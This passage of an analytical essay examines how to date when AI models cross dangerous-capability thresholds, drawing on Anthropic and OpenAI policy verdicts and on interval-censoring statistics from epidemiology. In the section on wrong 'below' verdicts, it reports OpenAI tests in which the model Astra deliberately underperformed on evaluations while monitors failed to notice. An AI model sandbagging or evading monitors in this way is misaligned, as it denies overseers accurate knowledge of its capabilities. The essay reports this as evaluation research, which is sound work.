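Better tools made a bigger difference to Opus 4.6, raising its result on low-level code from below the score Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work to well above it. Anthropic ran both tests before reaching its verdict, so it had no earlier verdict to withdraw. If it had used only the standard tools in February and tried the better ones in June, it would have recorded the model as below that score for four months when the model already had the ability.

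Some older verdicts may have this problem. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, where the tester takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but best-of-N can matter a great deal. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, which helps anyone who can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Best-of-N helps much less when checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

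To see what a retest does to the bracket, return to the invented example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, where the bracket ran from Birch's "below" verdict on 20 April to Cedar's "at or above" verdict on 30 September. Now suppose that a tester goes back to Birch with better tools and finds that it had the ability all along. The "below" verdict on Birch falls, so the left end moves back to Ash's test on 10 January. But Birch also becomes the first model known to have the ability, so the right end moves back to 20 April. The new bracket is

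10 January < C ≤ 20 April.

The new range of dates doesn't overlap the old one. An outsider who had been certain that the crossing happened between late April and September would have been wrong, only because one test was too weak. Ash now needs a retest too, because the developer probably tested it with the same poor tools.

The better tools, however, may not have existed in April. If the threshold concerns what a model could do with any tools, Birch crossed it by 20 April. If it concerns what people could actually do with the model, Birch crossed it only when the tools became available. If that happened on 1 August, the crossing falls inside the original bracket, and the developer's old verdict on Birch was correct at the time. Policies rarely specify which reading applies. The first is more useful for deciding whether to protect a model from theft, because a thief can keep the files and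 wait for better tools.

Retests of this kind mostly move dates earlier. A new success can overturn an old "below" verdict, but a new failure seldom overturns an old success unless the first test was faulty or the model had cheated. The left end of an interval is more likely to move earlier than to stay the same if it depends on one round of elicitation, at least while tools keep improving.

### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

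Anthropic has changed how it defines its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 it had two, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of CBRN-3. That threshold's successor, CB-1, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that could help only with a radiological weapon might have crossed CBRN-3 but could not cross CB-1.

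The higher threshold changed much more.

| In force from | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 (CBRN-4) | substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons |
| 24 February 2026 (CB-2) | significantly help, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| 26 May 2026 (CB-2, reworded) | stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team could complete a new weapon from design to use |

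Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the last version in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The world has perhaps hundreds of these specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19, and the baseline is a team with only the best AI models of 2023.

These details improve on "significantly help". An evaluator can ask a leading specialist whether the model did the specialist's job, and can at least describe the team the model is supposed to help. The threshold still isn't easy to test, but two people arguing about it are less likely to mean different things.

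Anthropic regards the May change as a clarification of what it had always meant. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's statement, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. The wording alone doesn't guarantee this, because a model could cross the new threshold without crossing the old one. For example, it could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 without enabling anything "far beyond" that.

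Anthropic's claim seems right for the one earlier verdict with a published reason. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview was below CB-2, partly because the model was poor at judging how complex an experiment should be. A specialist has to be good at this, so the weakness counts against the model under either wording.

### The June 2026 verdict on Mythos 5

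The new wording took effect 14 days before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its 9 June system card, Anthropic said it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

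That last statement comes close to the definition Anthropic had just replaced. Until 26 May, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic now believed that its model could significantly help teams of a similar or stronger kind, but its statement on uplift did not specify whether the help extended to weapons that harmful. If it did, Mythos 5 crossed the February version of CB-2 and stayed below the May version. The February definition would then date the crossing to June 2026 at the latest, while the May definition would give no latest date.

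There is no good evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to obtain this result. The May text is clearer. It is also stricter about the help required, though not obviously stricter about the harm. But Anthropic could have removed the doubt by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings.

Anthropic introduced safeguards with both thresholds in mind. Fable 5, the version for general use, kept the ASL-3 classifiers that block help with weapons and gained new ones covering biology and chemistry more broadly. Only a small number of vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. If a model does cross CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and the new classifiers on Fable 5 look much like an early version of this. As with Opus 4, the date when Anthropic introduced the safeguards does not mark the crossing of a threshold.

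The system card contains the actual verdict on CB-2. In the launch announcement published with it, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This was a general description of risk, but an outsider who read only the announcement could easily mistake it for an "at or above" verdict.

### Do gaps in the evidence favour "not crossed"?

The Mythos 5 verdict has prompted an argument that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards "not crossed". A developer needs evidence about the whole path from design to use to show that a model has crossed, but one missing or uncertain stage is enough to conclude that it hasn't. No ethical test can cover the whole path, so some stage will always be missing or uncertain, and the developer can conclude "not crossed" in good faith.

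A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the path has n stages, that a model really can handle all of them, and that the tests for each stage independently detect this with probability s. The developer declares a crossing only if every stage shows up, which happens with probability

sⁿ.

With four stages and tests that are right 90% of the time, the developer detects 66% of real crossings and misses a third. With ten stages, it misses about two thirds. If the developer cannot test one of the stages, s is zero for that stage and it cannot reach an "at or above" verdict, however capable the model is. These numbers are invented, but having a stage that cannot be tested is realistic for biological weapons.

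The argument is weaker when a developer has seen the model fail than when the developer has no evidence either way. CB-2 requires the entire path, so a model that clearly cannot do one necessary stage does not meet the threshold. Anthropic observed this kind of weakness in Mythos Preview's experimental design. Relying on a single shortcoming does not by itself make that verdict biased, though better elicitation might have removed the shortcoming.

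The policy's default verdict also matters. Anthropic's 2025 rule required stronger safeguards when the evidence was uncertain, and the company still treats models as having CB-1 capabilities without an end-to-end demonstration. A threshold that describes a final outcome therefore does not always create the bias, which appears when the developer must prove a crossing. The bias affects the recorded date even if the developer adds safeguards voluntarily, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

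OpenAI's Critical level also describes a final outcome, yet OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. The company could have the model attack real software under supervision and see whether the attack worked. Nobody can do the equivalent with a pathogen. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological risk is harder to observe and measure than hacking risk. So the argument is strongest for biology, where a "not crossed" verdict is fairly weak evidence for the left end of a bracket.

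One remedy is to add earlier thresholds that developers can test, such as how long novices take to complete a harmless laboratory task with AI, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan. Google's tracked capability levels partly do this. Crossings of these thresholds could be dated more accurately, but someone would still have to argue that crossing them is evidence about the final one.

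### The case for revising anyway

Developers should still revise their definitions as they learn more. In 2023, nobody knew which parts of weapons work would be easy for AI, and a company that kept its first guesses would now be giving precise dates for the wrong events. Some of METR's old tasks were confusing or easy to cheat on, so METR was right to fix or remove them, and any dates that moved as a result became more accurate.

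Anthropic did not promise that its thresholds would never change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it doesn't help anyone compare verdicts from before and after a change.

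Anthropic lists every version of its policy with the date it took effect and publishes marked-up copies showing most of the changes, so anyone can establish that "not crossed" meant something different for Mythos Preview in April than for Mythos 5 in June. The system card for Mythos 5 also has a log, which records that on 25 June Anthropic corrected its summary of the risk from misalignment from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Without that entry, someone comparing two copies might think that Anthropic had changed its mind about the model within 16 days.

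But a log of changes in wording doesn't show which older models meet the new definition. The May change is described as a revision of the threshold in the policy log and as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card, and neither document includes a fresh assessment of older models. METR did re-estimate old models on its new tasks, so we can tell that the two-hour date moved by 112 days. But it did so for only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others from public use. A developer that wants to check its old dates against a new definition has to keep the old models available for testing.

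## What can still be said about lead time

Lead time, the time from an alert to the crossing, can't be given as a single figure because the crossing date is unknown. But when the crossing lies between two known dates, the times from the alert to those dates are the lower and upper bounds on the lead time.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is the only one so far for which lead time has both a lower and an upper bound. OpenAI first treated a model as High, one level below Critical, on 5 February 2026. It crossed into Critical more than 141 and at most 208 days later, assuming that its verdicts were right and that it had no better model than GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Without the assumption about June, the lower bound drops to zero or below, but the upper bound stays the same.

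### Bounds from a known alert

Let W be the date on which an alert became known, and (L, R] the bracket for the crossing date C. Subtracting W from each part of L < C ≤ R gives

L − W < C − W ≤ R − W,

so the lead time lies in (L − W, R − W]. The width of this range is R − L, whatever the alert. An earlier alert moves the whole range up but cannot narrow it. Only tests closer together can do that.

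If no accepted verdict is "at or above", there is no R and the lead time has no upper bound, as with Google's hacking alert. If L comes before W, the lower bound is negative, so the alert may have come after the crossing.

For OpenAI, W is 5 February and L is 26 June. R is 6 August if the August version of Astra already had the ability, and 1 September otherwise. The lead time is therefore more than 141 days and at most 182 days in the first case or 208 in the second.

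Under the earlier assumptions about when OpenAI tested Sol, the lower bound on lead time could be from 127 to 154 days. OpenAI's staff also knew the February result before the public did, so their lead time was a little longer.

The lower bound matters more to anyone planning safeguards, because it is the time the developer definitely had.

### Why February is a debatable choice

High is a threshold with its own safeguards, and OpenAI did not present its first High designation as an alert for Critical. OpenAI has not specified how far High is below Critical.

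The February result was an alert, but for the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds" on three hacking tests, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could not rule High out, but it also had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and said the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The disagreement would matter for dating the High crossing, but it does not affect W, the day the warning became public.

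The alert could easily have come sooner. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High, but on the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, that model and its successor scored 87% and 90%. The difference is about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts at each), which may be luck. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, it also said that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Counting that statement as the alert would add five to eight weeks to the lead time.

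Later events have a claim too.

| Possible alert | Date in 2026 | Lead time in days, if Astra was Critical by 6 August | Lead time in days, if only by 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as High | 5 February | 141 to 182 | 141 to 208 |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 80 to 121 | 80 to 147 |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | 21 July | −25 to 16 | −25 to 42 |
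| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 6 August | −41 to 0 | −41 to 26 |

OpenAI had about half a year of warning or none, depending on the row. The last alert was the most informative because it concerned the right threshold and the right model, but it left the least time to act. The February alert left plenty of time but gave little indication of when a model would reach Critical. An outsider who chooses an alert after the crossing can pick the one that suits their argument, so a developer should name its alerts in advance.

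### When the alert level is also hidden

W is the date on which people learned something. A developer deciding how far below a threshold to place its next alert needs a different quantity, the time that models took to get from one level to the other. Both of those dates are hidden. Suppose a model tested on date A was below the alert level and one tested on date B had reached it, so the true date a lies in (A, B]. Then

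L − B < C − a < R − A.

The shortest possible gap runs from the latest date for the alert level to the earliest date for the threshold, and the longest runs from the earliest date for the alert level to the latest date for the threshold. The width of this range is the sum of the two brackets' widths.

HIV researchers face the same problem when they study the time from infection to AIDS, because patients' tests and check-ups give only a range of dates for each event. *Double Censoring and All That*, a statistical paper on such studies, describes the time between the events as "never observed exactly". It takes the term "doubly censored" for such data from De Gruttola and Lagakos (1989).

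If the alert level for OpenAI is a pass on all three canary tests, GPT-5.3-Codex sets B at 5 February. GPT-5.2-Codex sets A, but Headless Mode's *GPT-5.3-Codex* could date its release only to December 2025. If we use 11 December, when OpenAI released the related GPT-5.2, as an approximation for A, the gap between the two levels was between 141 and 264 days. That range is 123 days wide, compared with 67 for the lead time.

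The gap between levels cannot be negative if every Critical model has the skills that the canary tests measure, which seems likely. Lead time can still be negative, because a developer may run the alert tests only after a model has passed both levels.

Some values in the doubly censored range are also more plausible than others. Suppose each hidden date is equally likely to be any day in its own bracket, independently of the other. The gap would be within 10 days of its minimum only if the alert level came very late in its bracket and the crossing came very early in its own, which has a probability of about 1.3%. Treating the range as one ordinary bracket would put that probability at 8%. *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration*, a study of a blood test for recent HIV infection, repeats a warning from earlier researchers that this shortcut uses the wrong likelihood.

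The correct likelihood adds up every possible pair of dates:

∫ from A to B ∫ from L to R g(a) f(c − a) dc da,

where g is the distribution of the date for the alert level and f the distribution of the gap. *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* used this formula early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with exposure in one range of dates and first symptoms in another. Its estimates of f drew on many patients, whereas OpenAI has crossed into Critical once.

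### When a "below" verdict is wrong

The bounds assume that every verdict is correct, and the main concern is that "below" verdicts may be wrong. OpenAI said that Sol failed to complete a browser exploit "under the conditions tested", and added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

The invented example about Google's tests was one case of a general formula. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is over the threshold. Let s be the test's sensitivity, its chance of flagging a model that really is over. Assume that the test never flags a model that is below. A negative result can then come about in two ways. Either the model is over the threshold and the test missed it, with probability p(1 − s), or the model is below, with probability 1 − p. So

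P(crossed | negative) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and s = 0.7, this is 0.09/0.79, or about 0.11. The negative result lowers the probability of a crossing from 30% to 11%, so anyone who used it as L would have an 11% chance of starting the bracket too late. Reducing that chance below 5% would require a sensitivity of at least 88%.

A negative result from the same test is less reassuring for a stronger model. If p is 0.6, it still leaves a 31% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Because p rises as models approach a threshold, "below" verdicts become least reliable when the lower bound on lead time depends on them.

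Estimating s is the hard part, because it requires models known to be over the threshold. OpenAI had designated no model as Critical before September. It could now give Astra the test it used to clear Sol. If the test missed Astra, the June verdict would be nearly worthless. If it caught Astra, the verdict would be more credible, though a test that catches a model far above the threshold might still miss one just above it.

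Some of OpenAI's practices make its tests more sensitive. It measures capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort, according to its August supplement on Sol. It also counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses a task could otherwise look less capable than it is.

A newer problem, deliberate underperformance, may lower the sensitivity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which Astra deliberately did worse on evaluations than it could have, and the company's monitors did not notice. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the tests are not evidence that Astra hid anything on its own. They also don't cast doubt on the September verdict, because underperformance could only have made Astra look weaker. But they are a reason to trust future "below" verdicts less.

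### What one rejected verdict does to the lower bound

If the invented developer that tested Ash on 10 January, Birch on 20 April and Cedar on 30 September issued an alert on 1 March, then with Birch's "below" verdict as L, the lead time was more than 50 days and at most 213. If an outsider distrusts that verdict but has no proof that Birch had the ability, L moves back to Ash's test, 50 days before the alert. The range becomes (−50, 213], so the alert may have come up to seven weeks after the threshold was crossed.

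The economist Charles Manski developed an approach called partial identification for problems like this. The analyst first reports the range that follows from the weakest assumptions, then adds stronger ones one at a time, so that readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range and stop when they reach one they don't believe. The ranges for OpenAI's lead time from 5 February are as follows.

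| Assumption added | Lead time in days |
|---|---|
| Astra was Critical by 1 September | at most 208, no lower bound |
| OpenAI had no Critical model on 5 February | more than 0, at most 208 |
| OpenAI had no Critical model on 26 June | more than 141, at most 208 |
| The August version of Astra was already Critical | more than 141, at most 182 |

The assumption about 26 June has the largest effect, raising the lower bound from zero to 141 days. It is also the most doubtful, because the negative result on Sol may be false and OpenAI may by then have had the stronger research prototype that later broke into Hugging Face.

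Medical researchers usually assume that such cases do not occur. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Hazards Regression for Interval-Censored Outcomes With an Interval-Censored Covariate*, studied how HIV returns after patients stop treatment. They assumed that the level of virus crosses a threshold between two consecutive tests only if the results fall on opposite sides of it. This rules out a level that rises above the threshold and falls back between tests. OpenAI's prototype could have been a similar case, because the company built it and then deactivated it without publishing a conclusion about its hacking ability.

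I would therefore not rely on the 141-day figure. A range of more than zero and at most 208 days is much less informative, but it requires only the modest assumption that OpenAI had nothing Critical when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Midpoints

A single number is easier to quote than a range, and the midpoint is the obvious choice. The midpoint of OpenAI's widest bracket is 30 July, which would give a lead time of about 175 days, though the true figure could be up to 34 days higher or lower. The time between the two levels depends on two hidden dates, so its midpoint of about 203 days has a larger possible error, up to 62 days either way.

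Medical researchers disagree about midpoints partly because their intervals differ. The study of recent HIV infections, *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration*, accepted only patients whose last negative and first positive tests were at most 120 days apart; the average gap was 83 days. It assumed infection at the midpoint, on the grounds that the average error would be small. This is reasonable, because if infection was equally likely on every day, the average error for an 83-day interval is about 21 days.

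*HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* warns that using midpoints can severely bias yearly infection rates when the interval is a year or longer. Anthropic's possible bracket for its lower weapons threshold is about fourteen months. The HIV researchers preferred to draw random dates repeatedly from each interval, which carries the uncertainty into the final result. For a single crossing, though, random draws only reproduce the bracket and the assumption that every day in it is equally likely.

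Using the date of the first positive test instead is worse. In cancer trials, this makes patients seem to go longer without their disease progressing than they really did, according to *Improvement of Midpoint Imputation for Estimation of Median Survival Time*. For an AI threshold, it gives the longest lead time the evidence allows, so a developer that reports "208 days' warning" on this basis has chosen the number most favorable to itself.

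In a study of hundreds of patients, some midpoints are too early and others too late, so the errors partly cancel. No AI developer has this advantage. With one crossing, there are no other errors to offset the first, and even with several, the errors could all go the same way. If developers usually test a model just after an intensive stretch of training, most crossings will come late in their brackets and the midpoints will be consistently too early.

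### Tests prompted by suspicion

Standard methods for interval-censored data assume that the date of a test contains no information about the event beyond the test's result. Clinic visits scheduled every six months roughly satisfy this assumption, but a visit prompted by a fever does not, since the fever suggests a recent infection.

AI developers often choose when to test, and an unusually strong checkpoint is an obvious reason to run a test. Suppose that on each day after a crossing there is a 10% chance that staff notice the improvement and order the decisive test. The chance that Astra crossed in the last 10 of the 41 days before 6 August is then 66%, compared with 24% if all 41 days are equally likely. Under this assumption, the likelihood is no longer flat inside the bracket, and OpenAI appears to have detected the crossing much faster.

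OpenAI may have tested Astra for a reason unrelated to its crossing the threshold. The test took place in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. If the break-in was the reason for testing, the test date is almost no evidence of when Astra gained the ability. Staff could also have noticed a general jump in coding and missed a gradual gain in hacking, so the crossing might have come well before anyone became suspicious. Without knowing why OpenAI tested Astra that week, an outsider should not shift the probability in either direction.

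### What statistics can add with two cases

Turnbull's estimator is a standard tool for estimating how long something usually takes from interval-censored cases. It starts with any spread of probability over the possible durations. For each case, it then divides one unit of weight among the durations within that case's range, in proportion to their current probabilities. It averages these weights across cases to get a new spread, and repeats the process until the spread stops changing.

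There are perhaps two published lead times to use in this method. OpenAI's is between 141 and 208 days, and Google's is more than 52 days if we ignore its change of definition. We can divide the possible durations into three groups, 52 to 141 days, 141 to 208 days, and more than 208 days, and give each a third of the probability to start. OpenAI's case counts entirely toward the middle group, while Google's is at first spread evenly across all three. The middle group's probability is 67% after one round, 83% after two, and 92% after three, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

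The estimate would place every lead time between 141 and 208 days, based on one company's experience. Google's case would not change the estimate, because its range contains all of OpenAI's. The estimator also treats each lead time as a draw from the same distribution, although the two companies' alerts and thresholds measure different things. *Analyzing doubly censored data with covariates, with application to AIDS* extends the method so that the duration can depend on other factors. For AI, these might include the company or the type of threshold, but estimating their effects would require many more cases.

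Manski's approach avoids the false precision. At least one of the two lead times was longer than 100 days, so the share above 100 days is between 50% and 100%. For 180 days, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. These bounds are valid but not much help in planning. Similarly, *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration* reports that a team of HIV researchers calculated upper and lower bounds for the duration of recent infection and found them to be "of little practical use".

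Leaving out Google's unfinished case and averaging only the completed ones would tend to understate lead time, because alerts followed quickly by a crossing enter the record before alerts followed by a long wait. The COVID-19 study had to correct for a similar distortion. In a growing outbreak, people with short incubation periods show up in the data first, so the raw average is too low.

Turnbull's estimator would become useful with several dozen alerts and dated tests, but with two cases Manski's bounds are safer, even when they are too wide to support a conclusion.

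### A model of late detection

Historical data are so scarce that some researchers simulate the testing process instead. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long testers take to notice that AI has crossed a threshold.

They put danger on a single scale, y. A set of tests has a detection rate r(y), which is high where there are many good tests and low where there are few. The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. There are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the probability that testers have noticed the crossing is

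1 − exp(−∫ from y* to y r(u) du).

If the rate is a constant k, this becomes 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). Only tests at or above the threshold count towards the rate, because tests below it can show that models are getting closer but cannot detect the crossing.

Bova and colleagues simulated danger rising by one unit per time step, from 0 to 10. They compared a strong set of tests with a weak one that had a quarter of the detection rate.

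| Scenario | Strong tests: chance of a miss; average lag | Weak tests: chance of a miss; average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, even testing throughout | negligible; 0.5 steps | just under 0.1; 1.5 steps |
| Threshold at 5, hardly any testing above 6 | about 0.1; just under 0.5 steps | 0.4; 1.27 steps |
| Higher threshold, where there is hardly any testing | over 0.8; about 1 step | over 0.8; about 1 step |

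When testing above 6 almost stops, the weak tests become four times as likely to miss the crossing altogether, yet their average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27. The average includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect, and those are mostly the ones they detect early. A developer that reports how quickly it noticed past crossings is giving the same kind of average, which is of little use without an estimate of how many crossings it missed.

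The model also has a consequence for lead time that Bova and colleagues do not draw out. If testers notice the alert level after a delay of dₐ and the crossing after a delay of d꜀, then

recorded gap = true gap + d꜀ − dₐ.

When testing is thinner near the threshold than near the alert level, d꜀ will usually be the larger delay, and the recorded warning time will be longer than the actual one. If the alert is recorded 0.5 steps late and the crossing 1.5 steps late, the recorded gap is one step too long. With three-month steps, that is an error of three months. Bova and colleagues give good reasons to expect this pattern: severe dangers are harder to test for, and competition leaves companies less time to build new tests.

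The step counts are not forecasts, because Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and could not work out r(y) for any real set of tests. They concede that their assumptions are "unlikely to hold in practise". A single scale fits hacking particularly poorly, because models became good at finding flaws well before they could reliably exploit them.

### Evaluation windows

A follow-up paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), replaces some of the invented numbers with METR's early results on time horizons. It simulates a model every three months from 2025 to 2030, with horizons doubling about every seven months, and estimates when testers would notice that a model had passed a horizon of about two weeks.

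A full evaluation in this simulation covers tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of running it. A tester who is short of money drops the longest tasks first. If the range is wide, halving the budget removes roughly the last doubling in task length, and cutting the budget to a tenth removes a little over three doublings.

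Bova compared two ways of using the results to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR's curve-fitting method detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. The other method, a score that gives harder tasks more weight, is closer to how companies use benchmarks. Unless the budget was nearly full, the score reached its cutoff late and became increasingly likely not to reach it before 2030, because the missing tasks carried the most weight.

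This is a good argument against keeping an old pass mark after dropping the hardest tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the curve. The simulated models succeed and fail according to the same type of curve that METR's method fits, all with the same average slope, although Bova found that the real slopes varied considerably. The simulation is therefore an easier test of the method than real models are. Bova also measures lag as the median delay among detected crossings, so the earlier caution about missed crossings applies here too.

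### From alert to safeguards

An alternative measure is the time from a known alert to the day the safeguards are working. Both events happen in public or inside the company, so someone can record their dates. This measure doesn't require a crossing date, a bracket, or agreement about what "hardened" means.

OpenAI does well on this measure. The company activated its High safeguards for hacking when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, so the delay was zero days. The alert for the Critical threshold came on 6 August. By the next day, OpenAI said, it had "implemented universal monitoring" for all uses of Astra with tools. It released the model with its full set of public safeguards on 3 September, 28 days after the alert.

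"In place" still needs a definition, because controls are introduced at different times and a developer could choose the first date or the last. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was still "implementing" stricter security controls. It had already tightened its training and testing environments after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Astra's system card.

The measure also rewards late alerts, because a developer that waits until its safeguards are ready before declaring an alert will always record a delay of zero. The delay measures how fast a developer responds to an alert, but not whether it responded in time.

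A more useful figure is how long the model was over the threshold without safeguards, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. If safeguards started on date S, this figure is S − C days, which lies in [S − R, S − L). For the monitoring of Astra, S is 7 August. If the August version was Critical, OpenAI worked with a Critical model for at least 1 day and less than 42 days before that monitoring began. If only the September version was Critical, the range is −25 to 42 days, so the monitoring may have begun before the model crossed the threshold.

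How a developer uses the lead time matters as much as its length. OpenAI says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59% in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with attacks. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal work only in August, about six months after the first High designation. The monitoring also had a large computing overhead, about 20% according to Constantin. Overhead like that is a reason to build safeguards during the lead time.

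### What a lead-time statement should contain

An honest statement about lead time gives a range and enough detail for a reader to recalculate it. Developers already have most of the necessary facts in their records. The test dates would be the easiest to publish and, in OpenAI's case, the most useful.

| Item | For OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking |
|---|---|
| Wording and version of the threshold | 2025 framework, which OpenAI began to rewrite in August 2026; it quoted the same two conditions on 7 August and 1 September |
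| The alert, its date, and whether the developer named it in advance | first High designation, 5 February; not named in advance |
| Dates of the tests, separate from dates of publication | within a few days of 6 August for Astra's first published result; not published for Sol |
| Whose crossing it is, and which stronger models have no verdict | OpenAI's own; the research prototype has none |
| What prompted each test | not published |
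| Estimated chance that each "below" verdict was wrong | not published |
| Range, with the assumptions behind each end | 141 to 208 days if OpenAI had no Critical model on 26 June; 0 to 208 if it had none on 5 February |
| Date on which each safeguard took effect | monitoring of Astra by 7 August; public safeguards on 3 September |
| Corrections since publication | dated log in Astra's system card |
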